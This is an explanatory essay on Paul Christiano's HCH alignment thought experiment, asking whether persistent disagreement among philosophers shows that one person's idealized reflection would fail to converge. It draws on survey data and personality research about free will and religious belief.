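# Disagreement between people and disagreement within one person's extended reflection

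## What is HCH, and why would disagreement among philosophers bear on it?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it in January 2016 as a precise way to define what a person would conclude about a question if they had unlimited help from copies of themselves in thinking it through. Philosophers have argued for centuries about free will, God and the basis of morality without coming to agree, which could be evidence that HCH would not settle such questions either. Since HCH consults only copies of one person, that inference depends on what disagreement between people shows about where one person's reflection would end.

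### How HCH works

Christiano's definition starts with a human, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. This definition is deliberately circular. Hugh can work on a hard question by asking the machine smaller ones. Each reply is what a copy of Hugh would say, and that copy can ask the machine still smaller questions, without limit. Hugh is the base human, the person whose copies fill every position.

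*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organization Ought, gives the example of a worker, H, who has fifteen minutes per task and must find 351 × 5019. H can ask a separate instance of H for 300 × 5019, then another for 51 × 5019, and add their answers. Each instance sees only the question it received and the answers to its own sub-questions. Ought caps the total number of calls to H, and HCH is the case with no cap.

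A philosophical question can go through the same procedure. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend who has since died, when nobody else will ever know. Hugh might divide the question like this:

- Is it wrong to break a secret promise to a dead friend?
  - Can breaking the promise harm the friend?
    - Can anything harm a person who never finds out about it?
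    - If so, can it still harm them after they have died?
  - If it harms nobody, can it be wrong anyway?
    - Are there clear cases of wrong acts that harm nobody?

The copy asked "Can anything harm a person who never finds out about it?" imagines a woman whose husband deceives her all her life without her suspecting, and judges that he has harmed her. Another copy sees no reason why death should make a difference. The copy one level up combines the two replies and reports that breaking the promise can harm the friend. Hugh, at the top, then answers that breaking it is wrong.

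A different base human, Harriet, could fill every position instead. She is convinced that only experiences can harm anyone, and that an act that harms nobody is not wrong. Her copies return those answers from the bottom of the tree, and Harriet, at the top, answers that breaking the promise is fine. Neither she nor Hugh has made a mistake in reasoning. In the multiplication, every competent person fills in the same numbers at the bottom, but here the bottom holds starting commitments, which are the judgments, principles and standards of argument with which a person begins to reflect. These commitments shape the upper branches too, since somebody who distrusted imagined cases would never have asked for any. Harriet could go on to ask her copies why so many people feel that the deceived wife is worse off, and she might change her mind. But it is uncertain whether enough further questions would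 lead her and Hugh to the same answer.

In the original version, each copy answers once and can't be asked follow-up questions. Christiano later described a variant, strong HCH, in which Hugh can ask a copy follow-up questions and refer one copy to another. In Ought's model of this, Hugh sends a copy a message and gets back a reply and a pointer to the copy's new state. He can resume the conversation from any earlier state. Strong HCH therefore allows long arguments, but only among copies of Hugh.

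### Why Christiano proposed it

Christiano called HCH the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, while admitting that it had plenty of problems. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page from Christiano's blog on AI control, defines the value of an action as how good Christiano would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Such a specification is appealing because the designers of an AI system that aimed at actions of high value in this sense would not need to solve ethics or decision theory beforehand. The reflection would settle those questions, and until then the system would act on its best guess about the result. Philosophers use the term idealization for this sort of definition, which fixes what someone should believe or value by what they would believe or value under better conditions of thought. Because the plan leaves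 the unsolved questions of philosophy to the reflective process, it matters a good deal whether the process can answer them.

Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* puts the idea in symbols. Let J be a function that answers any question. Let R[J] be the function that returns, for each question, what Christiano would answer after a few days of work with J on hand to consult. If J = R[J], then further thought with J's help changes none of the answers, and J gives his considered judgment. He calls this state a reflective equilibrium, a term from moral philosophy for a state in which a person's judgments about cases and their general principles fit together after mutual adjustment. He notes that the outcome also depends on the person and the surroundings, "but let's hold those fixed". That simplification is reasonable for defining one person's judgment, but comparing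 people requires a separate R for each base human. Hugh's considered judgment then solves J = R_Hugh[J], and Harriet's solves J = R_Harriet[J]. The definition doesn't guarantee that these equations have the same solution.

For some questions, HCH gives the same answer whichever person it is built from, as long as that person can follow the right procedure. Christiano's example is whether White can force a win in chess. He would go through White's possible moves and ask copies of himself whether White wins from each resulting position with Black to play. The copies do the same one move further on, and a copy who receives a checkmate reports it. If every answer about the later positions is right, so is the answer about the earlier one, and by induction the answer to the original question is right too (given some care about drawn games, which could otherwise loop forever).

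A four-year-old cannot follow it, and would play terrible chess even with unlimited copies. Christiano takes this objection seriously. He replies that adults may be "universal" in a way that small children are not, because adults know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and have the time to use the answer. He attached a similar condition to HCH in 2016, when he hoped that practical approximations of it, built from prediction or learning algorithms, would stay true to the human's enlightened judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". Both remarks concern a threshold of competence. That threshold excludes the four-year-old, but it does not help us choose between Hugh and Harriet, who may both be prudent and wise and still start from different convictions about harm.

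### The 2012 precursor

The idea of defining a goal through one person's extended deliberation is older than HCH. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out to make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying a goal through a process that would work out what the goal should be. Christiano thought the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

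Christiano explained the set-up in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion on the web forum LessWrong. One person finds themselves in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. They would probably begin by making the place pleasant to work in and creating a community of emulations, of themselves or other people, to work with. They would then try to figure out what should be done. The process finally outputs a number, which the AI tries to control.

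The people who replied raised worries that still apply to HCH. One asked how anyone could tell whether a reasonably intelligent person is intelligent enough, given that "a village fool would fail". Another pointed out that the person builds the environment from scratch, so early choices would influence later ones and the whole might behave chaotically. This is a worry about path dependence, meaning that where a person's reflection ends may depend on the order or framing in which they meet questions and arguments. Christiano expected a person's values to change somewhat during reflection. He remarked that a person who discovered that they existed only in a hypothetical situation might well revise their view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

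### Is HCH one person thinking for a very long time?

People often describe HCH as equivalent to a single person thinking for thousands of years, but alignment researchers disagree about whether the description is helpful. Those who find it helpful have in mind tasks like choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, a buyer would visit every neighbourhood of every candidate city and compare them all on factors such as safety and price. Many copies of the buyer could make the same visits at once and pass their verdicts upward. Critics answer that this assumes the question can be split into manageable pieces, and that nothing in the structure of HCH resembles one mind working over a long period.

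The critics seem right that HCH is not structured like prolonged thinking. Ought describes a scheme that does resemble it, in which each instance of H receives the question and the previous instance's notes, and presents HCH's branching calls as an alternative to that scheme. Ought also warns that in a large tree, every copy may act sensibly given what they can see, while the whole computation goes wrong because nobody sees all of it.

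Somebody who thought for ten thousand years would change, and might lose convictions for reasons that have little to do with argument. HCH instead uses the same Hugh, fresh, for every question. Christiano describes each act of deciding in his earlier version as "the same two days unfolding over and over again". If Hugh's temperament (lasting personality traits such as extraversion) inclines him towards some view, it inclines every copy towards it too. Copies can still persuade one another through the answers they pass up the tree, but age and experience do not change them.

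### From disagreement among philosophers to HCH

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy". These questions include how the mind relates to the body, how we know about the external world, and what the fundamental principles of morality are. By convergence he means an increase in agreement over a period, and he counts it as large if it matches the increase in the hard sciences over the same period. His evidence includes a survey of professional philosophers and a comparison with mathematics. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved another seven, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems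 of Philosophy* (1912). Chalmers accepts that philosophers have moved somewhat on some questions, for instance towards atheism, and that they widely agree on smaller negative claims, such as that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, takes a bleaker view of unaided reflection in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. A proof can end a debate in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument is enough to end one in philosophy. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that may go on revising its output forever. The machine can count as having solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final output is correct, but an observer never knows whether it has made its last revision. Dai adds that individuals working alone have little chance of justified confidence on many philosophical problems, even if they spend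 their whole lives on them.

Neither author is writing about HCH in particular, but their observations supply the material for what can be called the disagreement argument:

1. For centuries, able people have reflected on the central questions of philosophy, with one another's arguments to draw on.
2. They have not converged on answers to most of these questions.
3. If that much reflection has not produced convergence, more reflection of the same kind will not settle the questions.
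4. HCH is more reflection of the same kind.
5. So HCH will not settle the questions.

Premise 3 is open to the objection that a few centuries of philosophy, with each philosopher taking part for a few decades, is very little compared with an unlimited supply of copies. The more interesting problem is in premise 4, which moves from many people to copies of one. Philosophers have historically started with different convictions, but a thousand copies of David Hume could deliberate for any length of time without including anyone who had started with Kant's. If philosophers continue to disagree because of differences between people, HCH removes the cause of the disagreement by using copies of one person.

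This is easy to miss because "settle" can have two meanings here. In premise 3 it means bringing different people to the same answer, which is between-person convergence. In the conclusion it could mean only that one person's reflection, repeated by different routes, ends at the same answer, which is within-person convergence. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* distinguishes the two. Chalmers points out that individuals may have converged on true answers even though the profession has not, and says that on optimistic days he can believe this of himself.

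### Three possible outcomes

Write A(h, r) for the answer that HCH gives to some fixed philosophical question when h is the base human and r is the run. Runs differ in things that ought not to matter, such as the wording of the question, the order in which considerations come up, or chance. "Undecided" counts as an answer. There are then three possibilities:

- Every base human reaches the same answer. A(h, r) is constant, whoever h is and whatever happens on the run.
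- Each base human reaches a stable answer, but different people's answers differ. A(h, r) depends on h alone.
- Even one base human reaches different answers on different runs. A(h, r) varies with r while h stays the same.

Different questions may have different outcomes. The chess question has the first outcome, at least among competent adults. The question about secret promises has the second if Hugh and Harriet would each keep their view however they approached it.

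Christiano's definition leaves room for the third, even though perfect copies given identical input should do identical things. *Implementing our considered judgment* uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, to show that at least one J satisfies J = R[J], provided that J may answer at random with fixed probabilities. The same J can therefore return different answers on different occasions. There may also be more than one such J. Suppose Hugh decides whether to trust his intuitions by asking whether his best theory supports them, and decides whether to accept the theory by asking whether his intuitions can be trusted. He can consistently answer yes to both questions or no to both. A tree in which every branch ends in a question that Hugh can answer directly avoids such circles, though a small change in how he first divides the question may still lead him to a different answer.

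Anyone who wanted to use HCH would need different precautions for each outcome. If every base human reaches the same answer, it hardly matters which competent person is chosen, though agreement wouldn't prove the answer correct. If each person reaches the same answer every time but different people reach different answers, choosing the base human amounts to choosing the answer, and most choices could be wrong on any question with a single right answer. If the same person's answers vary from run to run, the result depends partly on chance, however carefully the person is chosen.

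Actual philosophers may disagree because none of them has reflected for long enough, because each would eventually settle on a different view, or because the arguments are too weak to keep anyone at one view for long. Their disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires evidence about what correlates with people's views and how stable one person's views are over time.

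## What can a survey of many people reveal about one person's reflection?

A survey of philosophers usually asks each of them a question once. Suppose 60% answer yes and 40% answer no. Each philosopher might give the same answer however often, and by whatever route, they considered the question. Or every one of them might be torn, and a different conversation the day before would have changed many of their answers. The survey result is the same in both cases, but HCH's answer would depend on the choice of base human only in the first.

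Criminal sentences also vary both between judges and within one judge. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book of that name, calls it level noise when one judge is harsher than another on average, and occasion noise when the same judge sentences differently on a tired day and a rested one. One sentence from each judge would not show how much of the variation is level noise and how much is occasion noise.

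### Person and path

Take a question with two possible answers, and score A(h, r), the answer HCH gives with base human h on run r, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let p(h) be the proportion of h's runs that end in yes, and let m be the average of p(h) across the group. Each answer then has three parts:

A(h, r) = m + [p(h) − m] + [A(h, r) − p(h)]

The shared part, m, is the group's overall tendency towards yes. The part fixed by the person, p(h) − m, is how much more or less often h ends at yes than the average person does. This difference can come from temperament, starting commitments or anything else that h brings to every run. The part fixed by the path, A(h, r) − p(h), is the effect of wording, order or chance on that particular run. The same algebra works for ordinary people filling in questionnaires, with occasions in place of runs.

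Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the answers differ. For yes-or-no answers it equals m(1 − m), and it divides exactly into two pieces:

m(1 − m) = Var[p(h)] + E[p(h)(1 − p(h))]

Var[p(h)] is the variance between people. The other term, an average over everyone in the group, is the variance within people. The between-person share is Var[p(h)] divided by m(1 − m). It is 1 if the answer depends entirely on who is reflecting, and 0 if answers differ only because of the paths people's reflection happened to take.

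A survey that asks each person once can be used to estimate m, and so the left-hand side of the equation, but not how that total divides among the terms on the right. Surveying ten times as many people would improve the estimate of m but still wouldn't show how the total divides. *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on automated graders for AI systems, applies the same equation to repeated yes-or-no verdicts, because a single verdict on each item can be used to estimate only the total.

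### Three groups with one survey result

Here are three groups in which m is 0.6, so that a large survey of any of them finds 60% yes and 40% no.

| Group | Chance that a person answers yes | Two runs on one person agree | Two different people agree | Between-person share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 100% | 52% | 1 |
| Interchangeable | 0.6 for everyone | 52% | 52% | 0 |
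| Leaning | 0.9 for half of people, 0.3 for the rest | 70% | 52% | 0.375 |

In the leaning group, someone with a 0.9 chance of yes gives the same answer twice with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. For someone with a 0.3 chance, the probability is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and the average of the two is 0.70. Everyone's chance is 0.3 from the mean of 0.6, so the variance between people is 0.09, out of a total variance of 0.24. Two different people agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 in every group, so comparing one person's answer with another's doesn't help either.

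The leaning group's average chance of answering yes is 0.6, but nobody in the group has that chance. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives a medical parallel. Mood disorders are associated with higher cortisol on average, but when researchers studied 30 people one at a time, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

Repeating the process gives different results in the three groups. Suppose a designer runs HCH 101 times independently on each person and takes the majority answer. This removes most of the influence of the path while preserving differences between people. In the fixed group, it changes nothing. In the interchangeable group, the majority is yes about 98% of the time whoever the person is, so a question that split the survey 60/40 comes out almost unanimous. In the leaning group, people with a 0.9 chance of yes practically always end at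 yes and people with a 0.3 chance practically always end at no, so the final answers split 50/50.

We can infer one person's pattern of answers from the group's only in the interchangeable group. Psychologists discuss this issue using the term "ergodicity". *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021) describes a spreadsheet with a row for each person and a column for each occasion. If the process is ergodic, an average down one column matches an average along one row. Smoking is clearly not ergodic, since 20% of a population smoking doesn't mean that everyone smokes for 20% of their life.

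A relationship between variables across people can even reverse within one person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) give the example of typing in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have more practice, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. In six datasets, mostly about mood, Fisher and colleagues found that individual and group averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Philosophical convictions may well be steadier than moods, so these figures are a reason to measure individuals, but they don't estimate how much a person's philosophical views vary.

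To move from many philosophers to one, the disagreement argument needs an assumption like ergodicity, which here means that answers vary across philosophers in the same way they would vary across repeated runs of one philosopher's reflection. If philosophers are interchangeable, a 60/40 split among them shows that one philosopher's runs would also split 60/40. But then their starting commitments make no difference to where they end up, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of Kantians and Humeans arguing from different convictions. If each philosopher's commitments instead fix the answer they reach, that picture is right, and their disagreement is no evidence that any one of them would fail to reach a stable answer.

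### Free will in the PhilPapers survey

Real philosophers split almost exactly 60/40 on free will. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, or 23% of those invited. Among those who answered the question on free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Another 18.8% favoured libertarianism, on which we have free will and determinism would rule it out, 11.2% favoured the view that there is no free will, and 11.4% gave some other answer. (These add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view.)

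If we count compatibilism as yes and everything else as no, two independent answers from the same philosopher might agree anywhere from 52% to 100% of the time. We can't narrow this range just by looking at who accepted a view and who only leaned towards it, because confidence is different from stability, and someone can lean mildly towards compatibilism for forty years.

Ordinary people are even more evenly divided over compatibilism. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reanalyses a large cross-cultural study in which 47% of participants gave the compatibilist answer and 53% the opposite one. Knobe, an experimental philosopher, suggests that such a split need not come from differences between groups of people. One psychological process may draw people towards compatibilism while another draws the same people away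 from it. Each person would then be conflicted, but that wouldn't by itself make people interchangeable, since someone may feel both pulls and still give the same answer every time.

Some philosophers answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020, so their answers can be compared over time, which a single survey doesn't allow. On free will, support among them for compatibilism went from 60.8% to 62.0%, libertarianism stayed at 12.2%, the view that there is no free will fell from 14.8% to 9.5%, and other answers rose from 12.2% to 16.3%. Across the questions shared by the two surveys, most swings (changes in a view's popularity relative to its rivals) were under 2 percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

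The small swings are weaker evidence for that impression than they seem. PhilPapers calculates swings from group percentages, so a philosopher who abandons compatibilism cancels out one who adopts it. The free will figures are consistent with as few as 5% or as many as 77% of these respondents having switched answers. (Compatibilists made up 60.8% and 62.0% of respondents in the two surveys. These add up to 122.8%, so at least 22.8% must have been compatibilists both times.) If every respondent had picked a new answer at random in 2020, with that year's percentages as the odds, about 57% would have switched and we would expect the same totals. Comparing each person's two answers would show how many actually switched.

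Correlations between questions are better evidence against the idea that philosophers pick answers at random. For example, libertarians about free will are more likely than others to believe in God, with a correlation of 0.45. If philosophers drew their answers to each question independently, there would be no correlation. But this evidence too is compatible with path dependence, because a line of thought that leads someone to believe in God may also lead them to believe in libertarian free will.

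### Views that are still changing

So far p(h) has stood for where a person's reflection ends. A survey records what people think now, when they may still have much more reflecting to do. So a 60/40 split today could also end with everybody reaching the same answer, in which case the final answer wouldn't depend on the person or the path their reflection took.

A survey in which 60 of 100 philosophers answer yes and 40 answer no is compatible with at least three futures. In one, a tenth of those still answering no switch to yes every decade and nobody switches back, so only 14 answer no after a century and eventually nobody does. In another, four people switch in each direction every decade, and the split stays at 60/40 forever. In the third, nobody ever switches. A record of who had changed their mind, and in which direction, would be a first step toward knowing which future to expect.

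Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, argues that records of people changing their minds matter. She distinguishes static disagreement, in which neither side has ever held the other's view, from dynamic disagreement, in which one side used to hold the other's view. She also retells a story in which someone asks Arcesilaus, an ancient sceptic, why pupils of all the other schools went over to Epicurus but no Epicurean ever left. Such one-way movement might mean that one side has better arguments, though Woodard warns that people also change their minds because of social pressure or opportunism. Even a trend driven by arguments could stop before everyone had changed their mind.

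In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers similarly cautions against reading too much into present disagreement. Peter van Inwagen, who thinks arguments for substantive philosophical conclusions fail, counts an argument as successful if it would persuade ideal reasoners who began undecided. Chalmers replies that disagreement among actual philosophers falls far short of showing that no argument would pass this test, because humans are too far from ideal. He leaves open whether humans could answer the big questions without first making themselves more intelligent.

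### What data would separate the cases?

The most direct approach is to ask the same people the same question more than once. If two answers from one person agree with probability a, the between-person share is 1 − (1 − a) / [2m(1 − m)]. With m = 0.6 and a = 0.70, the share is 0.375, the value for the leaning group.

Two answers per person are enough to estimate the between-person share, but not to show how it arises. In a hypothetical second group, 37.5% of people always give the same answer (60% of them yes, 40% no), and everyone else answers yes with probability 0.6 each time. The between-person share is again 0.375, and two answers from one person again agree 70% of the time. Only a longer series of answers would distinguish this group from the leaning group. After ten rounds, about 15% of this group would have answered no every time, compared with about 1% of the leaning group. Fisher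 and colleagues recommend collecting many measurements from each person for this sort of reason.

Retests of real people can understate or overstate how much one person's answers vary. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and so look more fixed than they are. Over a decade, though, people read new books and lose old friends, and the effects show up in a retest as variation within the person. HCH would not include this variation, because all its copies come from one moment in a person's life. If Hugh was a libertarian about free will at thirty and is a compatibilist at fifty, the younger and older Hugh are two different base humans in HCH.

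Rerunning one person's reflection by different routes would be the closest test of the question about HCH, but someone who has heard an argument and then the reply can't go back and hear the reply first. Experimenters can instead randomly vary the order between people. If the groups' totals differ, order must affect some people's answers, as Bourget and Chalmers found for a pair of questions about sacrificing one person to save five. Equal totals would be less informative, because order could push some people towards yes and others towards no, and these effects could cancel out.

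Researchers can avoid the problem of memory by comparing people who share genes or an upbringing. In the interchangeable group, identical twins would agree 52% of the time, like any other pair. In the leaning group, twins who always had the same chance of answering yes would agree 70% of the time. Agreement above 52% in real twins would show that something they share affects their views, though it might be a shared path, such as having the same teachers and dinner conversations. Comparing identical with fraternal twins helps to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

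Personality tests can provide a minimum for the share of variance that lies between people. If a lasting trait correlates at c with people's answers, that share must be at least c², because a person's trait is the same in every run. A correlation of 0.3 would guarantee only 9%. The remaining 91% could come from the path, or from features of the person that nobody measured.

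## Do temperament and starting commitments predict philosophical views?

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher and psychologist William James described the history of philosophy as largely "a certain clash of human temperaments". He thought that temperament biases philosophers more strongly than any of their objective premises, but that they offer only impersonal arguments because nobody accepts temperament as a reason for a conclusion.

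James sorted philosophers into two types. The tender-minded go by principles, and are optimistic, religious and inclined to believe in free will. The tough-minded go by facts, and are pessimistic, irreligious and fatalistic. His lists mix personality traits, such as optimism, with philosophical views, such as fatalism, so part of the link between temperament and philosophy is true by definition. Researchers can test the rest by measuring personality traits separately from philosophical views and checking whether the two are correlated.

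In HCH there would be no clash of temperaments, since every copy shares Hugh's.

### Extraversion and free will

Most of the evidence concerns one trait, extraversion, and one view about free will, compatibilism. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) asked whether extraversion still predicts compatibilist judgments among people who know the philosophical debate. According to Pacific Standard's *Extraverts More Likely to Believe in Free Will*, they recruited 121 people, mainly through mailing lists for advanced students and staff in philosophy and psychology in Germany.

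The participants read that many neuroscientists think brain processes completely cause every decision, and that events before our birth ultimately cause those processes. They then read about John, who kills a shop owner because he needs money. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the killing was up to John, that he did it of his own free will and that he was morally responsible. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and took a ten-question true-or-false test on free will. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so guessing throughout would score zero on average.

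Schulz and colleagues found that warmer people agreed more strongly that John was free and responsible. Warmth, one of six facets of extraversion, accounted for 6% of the variance in these judgments (a correlation of about 0.24), and still accounted for 5% after they controlled for test scores. They concluded that expertise does not eliminate the influence of personality.

That conclusion requires experts, and few of the participants seem to have been experts. In *Diversity and Disagreement*, which collects two decades of their research, Feltz and Cokely (2024) report an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is apparently the test score, since the ratings of John ran from 1 to 7. A group of 44 philosophy graduate students averaged only 2.9 on the same test. Warmth mattered about as much for the more knowledgeable participants as for the others, but with so few high scorers, this is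 weak evidence about philosophers who have spent years on free will.

The correlation itself has better support. Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, combined 25 studies with 2,811 participants and found an average correlation of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.24). Eight of the studies were unpublished, which reduces the risk that the average reflects only successful experiments. But a test for publication bias came close to significance (p = 0.07). Other teams have also found the correlation, and it appears in English, German and Spanish.

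A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variance. If extraversion and agreement with compatibilism both follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more extraverted half of a large group would also be in the more compatibilist half, compared with 44% of the less extraverted half. Choosing only base humans who are equally extraverted would narrow the spread of their answers by about 2%.

Imperfect measurement makes such figures too low. Many of these studies measured extraversion with two questions, and people's questionnaire answers vary for many reasons. If the measures of extraversion and compatibilism each had a reliability of 0.7 (where 1 means no random error), a correlation of 0.2 between the measures would imply a correlation of 0.29 between the things measured. Even a correlation of 0.29 would account for only about 8% of the variance.

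### Murder, tax fraud and a philosophical argument

Extraversion predicts people's judgments about free will better in emotionally charged cases, such as murder, than in unemotional ones, such as when they are simply asked whether free will is compatible with determinism. In Feltz and Cokely's meta-analysis, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.09 respectively, and the smaller one could have been zero.

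In an experiment from Feltz and Cokely's book, the correlation was 0.32 among people who read about a man killing his wife and −0.06 among people who read about him cheating on his taxes. Feltz and Cokely suggest that extraverts care more about social harmony, and so may give less weight to excuses when someone does something terrible. If this is right, temperament might influence HCH's answer only when a copy considers free will by imagining a crime. Hugh could ask one copy the abstract question and another about the murder, then ask a third why their answers differed.

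An argument can also change which trait matters. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues against compatibilism with four cases. In the first, neuroscientists directly control a man's decisions; in the second, they programmed him in advance; in the third, his community trained him; and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where his genes and surroundings cause everything he does. Pereboom holds that the man is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between the cases is large enough to make him responsible in the last.

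Feltz gave some participants all four cases and others only the last. For that last case, extraversion correlated with judging the man free and responsible at 0.48 among those who read it alone and at −0.17 among those who read all four. Each group had fewer than 50 people. When Feltz repeated the experiment with about 90 people per group and a brain tumour in place of the neuroscientists, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

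Among people who had read the series, those who were more emotionally stable were more likely to hold the man in the last case responsible, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.22 in the two experiments. Feltz and Cokely think the earlier cases affected less stable people more strongly. Temperament therefore still seemed to matter after people had met an argument, but extraversion no longer helped to predict their answers. HCH would give Hugh far more arguments than these participants met, so a trait that predicts his first reaction may not predict his final answer well.

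### What professional philosophers believe

In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson measured views on philosophical questions such as free will, rather than judgments about John. They invited 3,683 people at leading philosophy departments and other major universities, and also advertised the survey online. The final sample was 314 philosophers, including 264 professors. Each answered the 30 questions of the 2009 PhilPapers survey, along with questions about personality, well-being, attitudes to numbers and life experiences.

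Yaden and Anderson preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly in advance. Several of these predictions drew on James's two types. They used a combined score for anti-naturalism, which is higher for people who believe in God, a non-physical mind, libertarian free will and three related views.

| Prediction | Correlation | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| More agreeable philosophers are more anti-naturalist | 0.07 | No |
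| More conscientious philosophers are more anti-naturalist | 0.06 | No |
| Philosophers with greater well-being are more anti-naturalist | −0.03 to 0.07, on five measures | No |
| Philosophers more interested in numbers are less anti-naturalist | −0.14 | Yes |
| Philosophers who rate themselves better with numbers are less anti-naturalist | 0.01 | No |
| Philosophers who do better on sums with tempting wrong answers are less anti-naturalist | 0.03 | No |
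| Philosophers more interested in numbers favour consequentialism, which judges acts by their results | 0.22 | Yes |
| Philosophers who rate themselves better with numbers favour consequentialism | 0.07 | No |
| Philosophers who do better on the same sums favour consequentialism | 0.07 | No |
| Philosophers who have had a transformative experience think a person would survive teletransportation | 0.05 | No |

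With 314 participants, each test of the failed predictions had about a 95% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, so anti-naturalism is probably less strongly correlated with agreeableness and conscientiousness than judgments about John are with extraversion. Two individual views did correlate with personality as predicted. Theists were slightly more agreeable (0.12), and philosophers who think zombies (beings physically like us but without consciousness) are possible were slightly more conscientious (0.13). But there were twelve such pairs of a view and a trait to test, so two weak correlations could well be due to chance.

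None of the predictions concerned extraversion. Yaden and Anderson included it in a wider search that compared every trait with all 70 answers to the philosophical questions. Because so many comparisons produce false positives, they multiplied each p-value by 70. After this correction, no correlation with extraversion or any of the other four major personality traits was statistically significant. They describe this as limited to no support for the idea that personality predicts philosophical views, and note that earlier studies had found otherwise.

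This search could easily have missed a correlation as small as the one in the extraversion studies. With 314 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to pass, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be missed about 40% of the time, and one of 0.1 about 95% of the time. Extraversion's correlation with a considered view may well be closer to 0.1. If extraversion correlates at 0.2 with an intuition, the intuition correlates at 0.5 with the view, and extraversion affects the view only through the intuition, its correlation with the view will be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

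Some other psychological measures did pass. Philosophers who deny free will reported more symptoms of depression and anxiety (0.21) and less satisfaction with their lives (−0.24). This fits James's picture of the pessimistic fatalist, but his own life suggests that a view can also affect mood. Yaden and Anderson recount that he resolved to make believing in free will his first free act, and that this decision helped him out of a long depression.

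### Starting commitments predict more than personality does

A philosopher's other views are much better predictors than temperament. In Yaden and Anderson's sample, believing that the mind is not physical correlated at 0.52 with believing in God and at 0.47 with believing in libertarian free will. Views of the mind therefore account for about 27% of the variance in belief in God, while agreeableness accounts for less than 2%.

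We should expect such views to be related. Most people who believe in God already believe in at least one mind without a body, so they have less reason to insist that human minds must be physical. In HCH, a commitment of this kind would affect many branches of the tree at once. If Hugh believes in God, his copies can rely on that belief when they consider the mind, free will or morality. But the correlations don't show which belief came first, or whether Hugh would keep any of these beliefs after examining the others.

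Political orientation predicts philosophical views that have no obvious connection to politics. Philosophers further to the right were more likely to believe in libertarian free will (0.30) and a non-physical mind (0.29). Religion probably explains much of this, since they were also more likely to believe in God (0.32). When Yaden and Anderson entered 36 traits and background variables into one analysis, religiosity was by far the strongest predictor of anti-naturalism (coefficient 0.58), compared with 0.16 for right-leaning politics and 0.11 for conscientiousness. But the anti-naturalism score includes belief in God, so part of its association with religiosity is built in. Yaden and Anderson also advise caution about this analysis, which they ran at a reviewer's request.

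The largest correlation Yaden and Anderson found between an experience and a view was 0.63, between having had a profound religious experience that changed the direction of one's life and believing in God. That would account for 40% of the variance in belief in God, but an atheist who had the same experience might not call it religious. When they asked instead about a transformative experience of feeling "closely connected to everything", the correlation fell to 0.22.

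An experience like this is as much a part of the base human as a personality trait. If Hugh had a religious awakening at twenty, every copy of him remembers it. Harriet's copies can read about such awakenings, but none of them has had one. If religious experience is evidence for God, as some philosophers argue, then Hugh and Harriet start with different evidence, and Harriet can't get Hugh's by consulting her own copies.

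### Twins and copies

Feltz and Cokely believe that heredity helps to explain why some philosophical debates last for generations. They argue that some biases are both heritable and so resistant to change that people are unlikely ever to agree on many moral questions. Schulz and his co-authors similarly suggested in 2011 that because people inherit much of their personality, and personality influences their intuitions, few of these debates "would be resolved by reason alone" (quoted in Pacific Standard).

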